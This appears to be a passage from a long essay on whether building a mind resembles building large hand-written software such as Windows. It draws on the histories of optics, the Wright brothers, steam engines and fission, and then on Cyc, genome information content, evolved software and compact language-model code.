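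His own story shows that knowledge may have little effect on what a firm does. In 1986 he was in charge of designing a business system for small computers at a consulting firm. A new manager tripled the team to meet an impossible deadline and chose a relational database that its makers had not yet finished for those machines. The programmer objected, lost his post and was assigned to write manuals. He then calculated, from the size of the database and of a typical client's records, that the finished system would need several times the space on the largest hard disk then available, which held 30 megabytes. He had predicted the design's failure before anyone built it, using only multiplication. When he told his colleagues, they said nothing. The firm continued the project, eventually cancelled it, and then promoted the manager.

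## What do optics, aerospace and physics show about building before and after a theory?

Programmers mostly lack a theory of large systems, but they may eventually find one. Other fields went through long periods of scattered trial and error, and some sped up greatly once somebody found principles that connected the results. One reply to the objection is therefore that slow progress without a theory is poor evidence about the pace after one arrives. A bolder reply is that people often build things before they understand them, so people trying to build a mind don't need to wait for a theory.

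Ali Rahimi, a machine-learning researcher, accepted a prize at a large conference with a speech comparing the field to alchemy, because it relied more and more on tricks that worked but that nobody understood. In December 2017 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, called the comparison "insulting" and "wrong", as Synced (2017) reported. He wrote in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that working devices have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". His examples were the telescope, which came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics and the computer before computer science. He thought the reason was that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He compared criticising his colleagues for lacking a theory to criticising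 James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot or Helmholtz, who helped to found the science of heat.

The histories of these devices differ more than LeCun's list suggests.

### Lenses and microscopes

Italian craftsmen were making spectacles by about 1290, and Dutch spectacle makers were selling telescopes in 1608. Descartes was the first in Europe to publish the exact law of how light bends when it enters glass, in 1637. So people made and sold useful lenses for about 350 years before they could calculate precisely what a lens would do. Craftsmen sometimes also did what theorists had thought impossible. Isaac Newton concluded that no combination of lenses could remove the coloured fringes around an image, but in 1758 the London optician John Dollond patented a lens made of two kinds of glass that largely removed them.

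In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell found that his equations for electricity and magnetism allowed waves travelling at the speed of light, and he concluded that light is such a wave. His theory united optics with electricity and magnetism and is one of the best examples of unification in science, but it made little difference to people who built microscopes. Ernst Abbe, the physicist whom Carl Zeiss hired in 1866 to improve his firm's instruments, relied on the wave theory of light from the early nineteenth century, which he could use without knowing what the waves consisted of.

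Zeiss's workers had made their lenses by trying combinations until the image looked good. Abbe wanted to calculate the lenses instead, and his first attempts were disappointing. He had kept the openings narrow to reduce distortion, yet older lenses with wide openings showed finer detail. In working out why, he found that fine detail in a specimen scatters light at wide angles, and that a lens must collect some of this light to form an image of the detail. From 1872 Zeiss built its microscopes to Abbe's calculations, and in 1873 Abbe published the limit that followed from his theory:

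d = λ / (2NA)

Here *d* is the smallest spacing between lines that a microscope can show as separate, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, depends on how wide a cone of light the lens takes in and on the material between the lens and the specimen. For green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres and an NA of 1.4, *d* is 550/2.8, or about 196 nanometres. In air NA cannot exceed 1, so *d* for this light cannot be less than 275 nanometres, and reaching 196 requires a drop of oil under the lens. Most bacteria are visible at that resolution, but most viruses are too small.

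Makers could now see that wider cones of light, oil and shorter wavelengths were worth pursuing, and that better polishing would not take an ordinary light microscope much below 200 nanometres. Abbe's calculations also showed that the available kinds of glass limited his designs, and by 1886 he and the chemist Otto Schott had produced new ones. Later inventors got past the resolution limit by departing from the formula's assumptions. Electron microscopes use far shorter waves, and Stefan Hell and others obtained sharper images with visible light by controlling which fluorescent molecules shone at a given moment.

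In optics, craft achieved a lot over nearly six centuries, and theory then made progress faster and better directed. The theory that transformed Zeiss's workshop was much narrower than Maxwell's.

### Newcomb and the Wright brothers

In 2010, Wood compared people who doubted that AI would see fundamental breakthroughs to the astronomer Simon Newcomb. He quoted Newcomb as stating in 1903 that flight is a problem "with which man can never cope", but Newcomb had only asked whether engineers might one day have to admit this. According to Today in Science History, Newcomb's essay first appeared on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. He reprinted it in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*.

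Newcomb's main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. He inferred that the smallest possible machine would be the first to succeed, and that it might carry a button. The scaling law is correct. Wright and Wright, in *The Early History of the Airplane*, recalled that as boys they built larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter and were surprised that the larger ones flew worse. But the law applies only to machines of the same design, as Newcomb pointed out, and designers could change the design. He was thinking of a flat wing and imagined the pilot moving at several hundred feet a second, unable to slow down without falling. In August 1901 Wilbur Wright was gliding on curved wings at about 24 miles per hour relative to the air, or 35 feet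 a second.

Newcomb also argued, much as the Windows objection does, that basic science had to come first. "We want a great discovery, not a great invention," he wrote. He noted that everybody had heard of Marconi, who built radio sets, but few remembered Maxwell and Hertz, whose discoveries had made radio possible. He turned out to be wrong about aeroplanes, because the Wrights succeeded without discovering any new law of nature.

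They did benefit from progress elsewhere. Martin Budden commented under Wood's post that engine improvements were not advances in aeronautics but were extremely useful for the aeroplane. When the engineer Octave Chanute introduced a lecture by Wilbur in September 1901, he said that the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier, and that some now weighed only 10.

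Wright (1901), in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, the text of that lecture, described a glider that the brothers had designed with the accepted equation for lift:

L = k S V² C

*L* is the lift in pounds, *S* the area of the wings in square feet and *V* the speed of the wind in miles per hour. *k* is the force, in pounds, that a one-mile-an-hour wind exerts on a one-square-foot flat plate facing it. *C* is the share of that force that a given wing turns into lift at a given angle. The brothers set *k* to 0.005, a value that the English engineer John Smeaton had introduced in the eighteenth century for designing windmills. They took *C* from the tables of Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot who had died in a crash in 1896.

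The glider had 308 square feet of surface, including a small rudder at the front, and the tables gave a *C* of 0.545 at an angle of 3 degrees. In a wind of 17 miles per hour the lift should therefore have been

0.005 × 308 × 17² × 0.545 ≈ 243 pounds.

The wind should have held up the glider and its pilot, who together weighed 240 pounds, like a kite, but it did not lift even the empty glider, which weighed 100 pounds. Wilbur put the true lift at about 80 pounds, scarcely a third of the calculated amount. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of August 1901, he also calculated that the glider should have been able to descend at about 4 degrees, but he thought it could not sustain a glide flatter than 8 degrees.

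The brothers eventually settled on a *k* of about 0.0033, close to the modern value of 0.00326 that NASA gives. That correction lowers the predicted lift to 160 pounds, still twice what they got. Wilbur also thought that their wind gauge read nearly 15 percent too high and that Lilienthal's *C* was nearly 50 percent too large. Because the equation squares the speed, correcting the gauge lowers the prediction to about 121 pounds, and correcting *C* lowers it to about 81. This agreement with Wilbur's estimate is partly luck, because his corrections were rough and he believed that stacking one wing above the other also reduced the lift somewhat. Still, the equation had the right form, and three moderate errors in its numbers, multiplied together, are enough to explain a threefold overestimate of lift.

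To get better numbers, the brothers attached a model wing and a flat plate to a wheel, mounted it on the handlebars of a bicycle and rode through Dayton. This method was too crude, so they built a wind tunnel, a box with a fan at one end. According to NASA, they tried between 100 and 200 small steel models in the autumn of 1901, then chose about 30 for careful study and changed only one feature at a time. Lilienthal's figures turned out to be right for wings shaped like his but not for wings of a very different shape.

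The brothers also checked a surprising result independently. Their measurements gave a square plate more pressure at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, contrary to everyone before them. If that was right, a weather vane made of two plates set 80 degrees apart should not stay pointed into the wind. As soon as it turned slightly, the plate at the smaller angle would receive more pressure and push it further round. They built such a vane, and it behaved that way.

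The Wright brothers used their new tables to design a glider that made nearly a thousand flights in September and October 1902. They had hoped to borrow a theory of propellers from shipbuilders, but marine engineers had only rules of thumb after a century of using screws. The brothers argued about the problem for months until they understood it, then designed their propellers entirely by calculation. These turned 66 percent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had managed. The brothers made four flights on 17 December 1903, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

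LeCun's statement that the aeroplane came before aerodynamics is therefore only half true. The Wrights could not explain why a wing lifts, but they had an equation, careful measurements and their own theory of propellers. The Navier–Stokes equations, which are exact equations for the flow of air, had existed for more than half a century, but nobody could solve them for a wing. Ludwig Prandtl, a German engineer, found usable approximations. In 1904 he argued that friction matters mainly in a thin layer of air next to the surface, and by 1918 he had a method for calculating a wing's lift and drag from its shape.

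According to Prandtl's method, the extra drag a well-shaped wing incurs by producing a given lift is inversely proportional to its aspect ratio, the ratio of its length to its width, so doubling the ratio halves this drag. The Wrights had already raised the ratio from about 3 in 1901 to about 6 in 1902, based on their measurements. Prandtl explained why such a change helps, and designers could then calculate its effect without testing every new wing.

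### Steam engines and the atomic bomb

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and the theory of such engines came 112 years later. In between, engineers improved them by careful tinkering. Smeaton, the source of the Wrights' faulty coefficient, built an experimental engine around 1770, varied its parts one at a time and roughly doubled the work a Newcomen engine did per unit of coal. Watt saved much more coal by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which kept the main cylinder hot. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot still complained that people hardly understood the steam engine and improved it almost by chance. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021) treats thermodynamics as the best example of knowledge that flows "uphill", from practice to general laws.

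Carnot imagined an ideal engine that takes in heat at one temperature and gives some of it off at a lower one. As *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) explains, he argued that the ratio of work to heat in such an engine depends only on the two temperatures. In modern terms, any engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat into work, where T₁ is the higher temperature and T₂ the lower one, both measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 160°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 1 − 313/433, or about 28 percent. The engines of Carnot's day managed only a few percent, so they had plenty of room for improvement, and hotter steam would raise the limit further. Carnot reached this result although he wrongly thought of heat as a fluid that can't be created or destroyed. Rudolf Clausius later corrected the mistake and used Carnot's principle to define entropy.

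Progress did not become fast as soon as this theory appeared. Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine as close to Carnot's ideal as he could, and in 1897, 73 years after Carnot's book, he demonstrated one that turned about 26 percent of its heat into work, well above the steam engines of the time.

The atomic bomb took less than seven years. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin fired neutrons at uranium and found barium, an element with a little over half uranium's atomic weight, which they could not explain. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and calculated how much energy this releases. Other physicists soon confirmed that each split also releases two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If two neutrons from each split go on to split another nucleus, the number of splits keeps doubling. A kilogram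 of the right kind of uranium contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei, so about eighty doublings are enough to split them all, which takes less than a millionth of a second.

Physicists could do this arithmetic before anyone had collected a gram of the material. They made mistakes. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated the smallest amount that would explode at under a kilogram, when the true figure is tens of kilograms. But they were right that a bomb was possible, and they knew roughly what its builders would have to do. The United States tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945. Three weeks later it dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima. The uranium bomb had a simpler design, and its designers trusted their calculations enough to predict that it would work without a full test. According to premise 2, programmers cannot make this kind of prediction.

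Even here, theory guided the work only after Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission by accident, a result that surprised nearly every physicist. This was possible because physicists had already spent decades studying the nucleus.

### Which reply does each history support?

Spectacles and the steam engine are the best cases for LeCun's reply. People built, sold and improved them for generations without a theory. If a mind is like a steam engine in this respect, people could build a mind even if premise 2 is entirely true.

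Fission supports a different reply. No amount of tinkering with explosives would have led to an atomic bomb, so someone looking at the slow improvement of explosives in 1935 would have learned nothing about the bomb of 1945. The theory also came first in satellite navigation. According to Quanta Magazine, the positions on people's phones would drift by about seven miles a day without Einstein's general relativity. Such cases show that slow progress can be a bad guide to the next decade. But they also support the objection's point that people may make no progress until they have the theory.

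Theory made existing work on microscopes and wings faster and showed what further progress was possible. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel economics prize, made a similar but more general argument. According to the prize announcement, innovations can keep following one another only if people know why things work as well as that they work. Econlib explains that his 2002 book *The Gifts of Athena* distinguishes recipes, which people mostly find by trial and error, from explanations. People who have only recipes can reach dead ends because they can't tell why the recipes work. If AI is like this, the objection is right that missing theory slows the work down, but wrong to treat the present pace as permanent.

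A defender of superintelligence who cites all of these cases has to say which of them AI resembles, because they suggest watching for different things. If AI develops as steam engines did, the thing to watch is what the latest machines can do, rather than the discovery that would matter if it develops as the atomic bomb did.

Cases are hard to classify because nearly every invention came after some theories and before others. LeCun listed radio among the devices that preceded their theory, meaning information theory, while Newcomb used it as his example of a device that depended on prior discovery, meaning Maxwell's, and both were right. The critic Thomas Krendl Gilbert used this ambiguity against LeCun, telling VentureBeat that the engineers of the past built on natural science they already understood, whereas the makers of large language models have no such science to build on. This is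 wrong about early telescopes and about steam engines, whose builders knew about as little of the underlying science as Carnot complained. It is a fair description of the Wrights, who knew Newton's laws of motion and could measure a force. They were probably helped most by testing steel model wings a few inches long in a wind tunnel, which gave them numbers they could use to design a wing more than thirty feet long. Today's AI developers have something a little like this in scaling laws, formulas fitted to small training runs that predict the error of larger ones.

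### The case against the analogy

Everything on LeCun's list eventually worked, so the list can't show how often a field without a theory goes on to get one. It leaves out the fields that never did. Newcomb made this point in *Is the Airship Coming?*, two years before the Wrights flew. People say "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible," he wrote, but this is not a sound inference about a wonder that people have long sought and never found. He recalled that Congress had recently sent a party to Texas to make rain with explosives, and that enthusiasts had ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd. Newcomb was wrong about aeroplanes, but the inference is still unsound. A fairer test would take all the crafts that lacked a theory in, say, 1800 and count how many had one by 1900. Neither LeCun nor Wood offered anything like that.

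A theory may also show that a project's goal is impossible. For two thousand years mathematicians tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compasses. In the nineteenth century they proved that it can't be done. Thermodynamics likewise ruled out many designs for perpetual-motion machines. Alchemy is an awkward case for both sides. Quanta Magazine describes it as a useful and perhaps necessary forerunner of chemistry, but also as a field that "overpromised and underdelivered". Chemistry gave people dyes, fertilisers and drugs, and it also explained why no alchemist had turned lead into gold. The possibility that a theory will rule out the goal is less worrying for human-level AI than for most projects, because human brains already exist, but there is no known example of a superintelligence.

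In other fields the theory is good but control is still poor. Plate tectonics, which geologists accepted in the late 1960s, explains where most earthquakes happen but hasn't allowed anyone to predict the day of one. Physicists understood nuclear fusion well enough to set off a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but seven decades later nobody had built a commercial fusion power station. Similarly, the Navier–Stokes equations were of no use to the Wrights because an exact theory does not help a designer who cannot calculate with it. Parnas made the same complaint about the logic of programs.

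Parnas's work also suggests a more specific reason to doubt that these cases apply to software. Light, air and steam are continuous in the sense he described, so the Wrights could measure a wing every two and a half degrees and assume that nothing strange happened in between, which a programmer can't assume about software. If theories are easier to find or more useful for continuous systems, then optics, aerospace and heat are a biased sample for judging software.

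Cryptography, like software, deals with discrete symbols. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), by a computer scientist who teaches the subject, also compares early cryptography to alchemy. For centuries people invented ciphers and other people broke them. In the 1940s Claude Shannon proved that a cipher can be perfectly secret only if its key is at least as long as the message. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described how two strangers can agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear, which few people had thought possible. So a discrete subject can acquire a theory, and fairly quickly. But cryptography is a narrow field with precisely defined problems, like the areas of programming that have good theories. Most modern ciphers also still depend on unproven assumptions.

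The histories also give no reason to think that a theory is close. Steam engines were useful for about a century before there was a theory of them, and lenses for several centuries. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) do argue, in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, that a theory of how neural networks train and perform is already emerging. But a theory of networks need not be a theory of intelligence. *Quick Paper Review*, a response to their work, noted a lot of pessimism about theories of deep learning among academics and the people who build AI.

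On the other hand, experts can easily miss how close they are. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Wilbur Wright predicted in 1901, after a disappointing season with his new glider, that people would not fly in his lifetime. He flew two years later. Objectors who see no theory coming therefore have only weak evidence for their view, as do optimists who expect one because of the history of other fields.

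### When would money be enough?

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked what evidence would show that AGI had become a problem that a government could solve within a few years by spending enough on it, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. They called this stage the "runway".

Their main idea was that problems differ in "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide them into parts and work on the parts at the same time. If the American government had spent 40 percent of national income on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 there was a list of separate problems, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, and thousands of people could work on them. Early aviation fits this description well. Hiram Maxim spent $100,000 on a flying machine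 and gave up, and the French government paid for another that failed. Neither project had a good way to balance a machine in the air. The Wright brothers, who owned a bicycle shop, found one with far less money.

Levin and Maas proposed six signs that a field is getting close:

- Researchers have a list of sub-problems that would add up to a solution.
- They can estimate how much extra performance they would get from more computing power, data or training time. (Scaling laws supply part of this.)
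- Progress depends more on things that money can buy, such as computers, than on rare discoveries.
- There are several ways around each likely obstacle, so one failure doesn't stop everything.
- Experiments give results quickly. Wilbur reckoned that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air over five years, whereas the wind tunnel allowed the brothers to test dozens of wings in a few months.
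- Laboratories and governments behave as if they know how to use much more money.

In 2020 they judged it most likely that AI research had not reached the runway. Much of their evidence was of the last kind. No AI laboratory had a multibillion-dollar annual budget, although five technology companies each spent over $10 billion a year on research and development and could have funded such a laboratory. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, took about 0.4 percent of American national income at its peak, equivalent by their estimate to roughly $80 billion a year.

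That evidence has since reversed. Microsoft alone expected to spend about $80 billion on data centres for AI in its 2025 financial year. By Levin and Maas's standard, this suggests that companies now think they can buy progress. It doesn't show that they are right, since some of the money serves existing customers and many companies can misjudge a technology at the same time. DARPA, the American defence research agency, made a similar misjudgement between 1983 and 1993, when it spent about $100 million a year on a programme aimed at something like AGI without understanding what it would take.

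Levin and Maas also considered the possibility that there is no runway, because a single late discovery would quickly turn existing computers and methods into AGI. They thought this would be surprising, since the bomb, the Moon landings, the Human Genome Project and other comparable efforts had all needed engineering on a huge scale. But their examples are all famous large projects, which leaves out cheap inventions like the Wrights' aeroplane. A discovery that cheap would produce few of the six signs beforehand, and Levin and Maas accepted that nobody could rule one out.

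## Is building a mind like building an operating system?

Premise 3 puts a mind in the reference class of large hand-written programs, meaning that those programs are the past cases to use in forecasting how its development will go. Anyone who accepts the premise therefore has to rule out a possibility that Levin and Maas left open, that a single discovery requiring few resources could lead to AGI. If the class is right, AGI should arrive late, over budget and full of faults, as Vista did.

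Windows matters for the objection because people had to write an enormous number of parts, and one faulty part can make the others fail. A mind is comparable to Windows only to the extent that it shares these two properties. Calling a mind a program doesn't show that it does, since a few lines that sort a list are also a program.

### Mars or a mathematics problem

In 2010 readers of LessWrong argued about this choice. A commenter called komponisto thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute treated AGI like a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, which a few people in a basement might suddenly solve. AGI seemed to komponisto more like colonising Mars, and so a century or two away rather than a few decades.

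Another reader objected that colonising Mars is a concrete problem for which anyone can list the requirements, such as rockets, fuel and life support, but that nobody knew how to write such a list for AI. komponisto thought the list did exist in outline. Programmers would have to assemble thousands or even millions of narrow AI programs, because the brain also seemed to consist of many specialised modules. komponisto also suspected that any AGI would have a very high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest program that could produce it would be very long, so a handful of people could not hold the source code in their heads.

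Yudkowsky asked whether a thousand animal species with a thousand different abilities would equal a human if they cooperated. A reader, komponisto, answered that they would if a powerful enough process, such as natural selection or design by clever programmers, had shaped how they fitted together. Another reader couldn't see how an archer fish's skill at shooting down insects and a chameleon's independent eyes could ever combine to produce the ability to read.

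komponisto's answer moves much of the difficulty from the parts to the way they fit together. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build AGI, thought the same. In 2012 he gave three reasons why nobody had succeeded yet: weak hardware, little funding, and what he called the integration bottleneck. In his view, intelligence depends on patterns that emerge across a whole system. No single algorithm was known to produce them, and researchers who combined several algorithms had not yet combined them in the right way.

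These views imply different patterns of progress. komponisto imagined that a machine with 900 of its 1,000 parts would already be useful, like a squirrel that could play chess and search the web. Progress would then be gradual and easy to see, as it is with an operating system. On Goertzel's view, a machine that lacked one vital connection could look like a failure until someone supplied it. The economist Robin Hanson also expects intelligence to consist of many modules, with no grand theory behind them. All three views leave open who or what has to make the parts.

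### Thirty million rules

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense as rules in formal logic so that a computer could reason with them. He expected that once people had entered enough rules by hand, Cyc would begin to learn by itself, from reading and from its own experiments.

Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the method in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). Suppose someone sees their daughter take her first step. A computer can infer that this person is smiling from rules such as these: a daughter is a child; people love their children; a first step is an accomplishment; people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something; happy people smile. Each rule has exceptions, so the result is a good argument but not a proof.

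Cyc's staff found the rules by asking what a writer had left unsaid. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse. If "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. So Cyc needed rules that horses have heads and barns have roofs, and that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another horse. The staff made each rule as general as they could. With a separate rule for each pair, telling 10,000 kinds of living thing apart would have taken on the order of a hundred million rules. The staff needed only one because they connected Cyc to the biologists' classification of species.

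Even so, general reasoning over so many rules was far too slow. The programmers added special-purpose reasoners, each a shortcut for one kind of question. Their number grew from 20 in 1989 to more than 1,100.

Lenat estimated in 1986 that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. By the 2020s his team had spent about 2,000 person-years, in line with his estimate, but had written far more rules than he expected. In *Cyc*, a history of the project, Liu counted 30 million rules and a cost of $200 million. That is about 15,000 rules per person per year, or sixty every working day. Hiring more people would not have sped up the project, because Lenat's experiments with larger teams generally lowered the total output.

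Cyc did find customers. The CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic were among those who asked for its help, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. But Cyc never started learning in earnest, despite repeated predictions that it soon would, according to a passage by Liu quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). Liu found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence, and complained that its makers' secrecy made it hard to judge. Lenat thought that Cyc could make language models more trustworthy, because it can show every step of its reasoning.

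Cyc strongly supports premise 3 for anyone who plans to write a mind by hand. It had the slow pace, the endless special cases and the problem of large teams, and unlike Windows it never did the job its makers intended. But Cyc is only one project with one design, and many people who expected human-level AI never planned to build it that way. In his 2001 reply to Lanier, Kurzweil named Cyc as an example of what he was not proposing.

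### How much fits in a genome?

Kurzweil tried to measure the size of a mind directly, and argued that the brain's design takes up less space than Microsoft Word. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. Each letter is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, which makes six billion bits, or about 750 million bytes (Kurzweil rounded this to 800 million). Much of that is repetition; one sequence recurs hundreds of thousands of times. In 2001 he estimated that removing the redundancy left 23 million bytes. In 2010 he put the compressed genome at 50 million bytes and assigned half of it to the brain. At 25 bytes a line, that half is a million lines of code, a fiftieth as many as Vista has.

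His figures for compression are too low. Sousa, Pinho and Pratas (2024), in *JARVIS3*, reported the best result so far for the complete human genome, about 539 million bytes. But a lossless compressor has to keep every letter, including the many that seem to do nothing. A fairer measure counts only the letters that evolution has preserved because mutations in them tend to do harm. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, discussed a comparison of 240 mammals which found that at least 11.6 percent of the genome, or 332 million letters, has been preserved in this way. At two bits a letter, that comes to 83 million bytes. Some of this DNA has little to do with the brain, and the count will have missed some useful DNA found only in humans and their near relatives.

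So Kurzweil's estimate was probably off by a factor of a few, which hardly affects his conclusion. At his rate of 25 bytes per line, 83 million bytes are 3.3 million lines. Even the whole uncompressed genome would be 30 million lines, fewer than Vista has.

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist P. Z. Myers objected to the premise, arguing that the brain's design is not in the genome at all. He wrote that the genome holds a set of molecular tools, and the brain develops as cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a small protein of 184 amino acids, which by Kurzweil's reckoning would need about 12 bytes of code. Nobody could calculate what RHEB does from its sequence, and biologists had learned it only by changing one protein and measuring what happened to others. Myers thought the genome was better described as data, and that the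 real program was the whole course of development.

Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to build a brain by decoding DNA, and that he had been replying to people who thought a brain would need trillions of lines of code. He also pointed to the brain's repetition. By his account, the cerebellum contains a module of four types of neuron that recurs about ten billion times. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, objected that nobody would count the transistors in an Intel chip and conclude that operating systems and games must be simple. He added that a perfect copy of the chip would not include the games, and that each of the repeated neurons is unique in ways the genome does not specify.

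Kurzweil and Myers were each partly right. Kolmogorov complexity helps show where, because it depends on the language of the description. A genome is short in a language that living cells can read. Translating it into an ordinary programming language would add, at most, the length of a program that simulates the relevant chemistry of a cell and a womb. Myers was right that Kurzweil had left this program out. Nobody has written it, so nobody knows how much it would add. The basic laws of physics are brief, but a simulation that started from them would be hopelessly slow.

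The Intel analogy is less successful. Programmers write Word and the games that run on a chip. A child's knowledge also comes from outside, but the child gets it by looking at the world, talking to people and reading, and a machine could do much of that too. Even if neurons are as varied as snowflakes, a builder who wants some working mind can let chance supply the differences between them, as it partly does in the womb. The builder would need to reproduce the exact differences only to copy a particular person's mind.

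In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues estimate that the genome holds around 10⁹ bits, while a list of every connection in the human cortex would need at least 10¹⁵. The genome has no room for such a list, so it must contain rules for wiring instead. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size, but it won't enable a spider to spin a web. This leaves open whether short rules can also encode a skill.

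Researchers trained an artificial neural network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. (Weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how strongly the network's units affect each other.) It reached 98 percent accuracy. They then trained a second network, with only about 2,000 weights, to act as a genome. Given the labels of any two units in the first network, it produced the strength of the connection between them. A digit recogniser whose weights all came from this genome got 94 percent right before it had seen any examples, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

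Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, proposed that real genomes work in a similar way. They describe the genome as a compressed model of the organism, produced by evolution and unpacked during development. This fits both Kurzweil's point that the description is short and Myers's point that growth is a long process.

The digit experiment also shows that short things can be very hard to find. The researchers found their 2,000 numbers only by repeatedly training the full-sized network and compressing the result, and the compressed knowledge didn't help in learning to recognise clothes. There are 2 to the power of 200 million different files of 25 million bytes, a number with about 60 million digits. The genome argument is therefore good evidence that a mind need not be longer than Windows, but almost no evidence about when anyone will write one.

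### Why people don't evolve software

Natural selection did find such a file without a theory. Anthony Zador, one of the researchers behind the digit experiment, wrote in *A critique of pure learning* that this took hundreds of millions of years and countless quadrillions of animals. McCabe had suggested that programmers might get a mind in the same way.

Direct attempts to evolve software have so far gone badly. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) looked for cases in which a computer had evolved a non-trivial program from scratch without human help, and found none. He counted a program as non-trivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it, which is a low standard. One project, "AI Programmer", needed 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and about six million for one that printed "I love all humans". A survey he quoted had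 found no evolved program with more than two nested loops.

One of his two main reasons was computing power. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had estimated how much would be needed to simulate, within one year, all the nervous systems in a billion years of evolution. Even their lowest figure, 10³¹ operations a second, was about 80 trillion times the speed of the fastest supercomputer in 2018. Engineers could surely use far less, since evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, but nobody knows how much less.

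Yampolskiy's other reason is more interesting for the Windows objection because it extends Parnas's point about discrete systems to evolution. Selection works well when small changes make a thing slightly better or worse, because it can then accumulate improvements step by step. Working programs are scattered among vastly more broken ones, so selection has no series of small improvements to follow.

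Evolutionary search has done better since then with help from language models. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used them to propose changes to programs and kept the versions that scored best. Its results included a faster way to multiply certain matrices. But the models had learned from code that people wrote, and the search usually began with a working program, so this was far from evolving programs from scratch.

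A neural network avoids this problem because, unlike ordinary code, it has weights that can change by tiny amounts. If one weight goes from 0.500 to 0.501, the output usually changes only a little. Training measures the network's error on some examples, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error, and moves each weight a little in the better direction. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. The result is a very large program, in the broad sense, produced by small adjustments rather than written by a person.

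### Eight thousand lines and two billion weights

People can write a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, with very little code. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has spent years making that code as short as possible. *minGPT*, his early teaching version, defines the network in about 300 lines. His *microgpt*, from February 2026, has 200 lines of plain Python that define the network, calculate the slopes, train the model and produce new text, and he wrote that "everything else is just efficiency."

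A more practical example is nanochat, a complete system in the style of ChatGPT, with training and a web page for talking to the model. It has around 8,000 lines of code (Willison, 2025, *nanochat*). Karpathy used it to train one of the models, which has 1.9 billion weights, on 38 billion tokens of text in about 33 hours for about $800, according to the project's own description in *nanochat*. That model has roughly 240,000 weights for every line of code. At two bytes each, the weights fill 3.8 billion bytes, while the code would fill 320,000 bytes if each line had 40 characters.

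The gap is far wider for large models. At the end of 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with 671 billion weights, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In the model's published code, the file that defines the network is under a thousand lines long. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has about a trillion weights and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens.

komponisto was therefore right in a way about complexity, since nobody could hold a trillion weights in mind. But one person can hold the source code. The weights follow from the code, the training text and some random numbers, so most of their complexity must come from the text, which millions of people had written for other purposes. It also turned out that one network could pick up many narrow abilities at once. The same few hundred lines learn French or Python depending on what text goes in, and nobody has to write a module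 for each.

Microsoft has to write more code to make Windows do something new, but a laboratory can often give a model new abilities by using more or different data with much the same code. This is the strongest reason not to class a mind with hand-written programs. Premise 3 needs a link between what a system can do and how much code people must write, and that link is weak for models.

Karpathy's "just" hides a lot of work, however. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so his $800 model needed about

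6 × 1.9 billion × 38 billion ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁰ operations.

Plain Python might manage ten million operations a second, and at that rate the job would take more than a million years. It took only 33 hours because nanochat runs on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips and on PyTorch, a free library with well over a million lines of code, which in turn depend on drivers, compilers and an operating system. People wrote all of that software by hand over decades.

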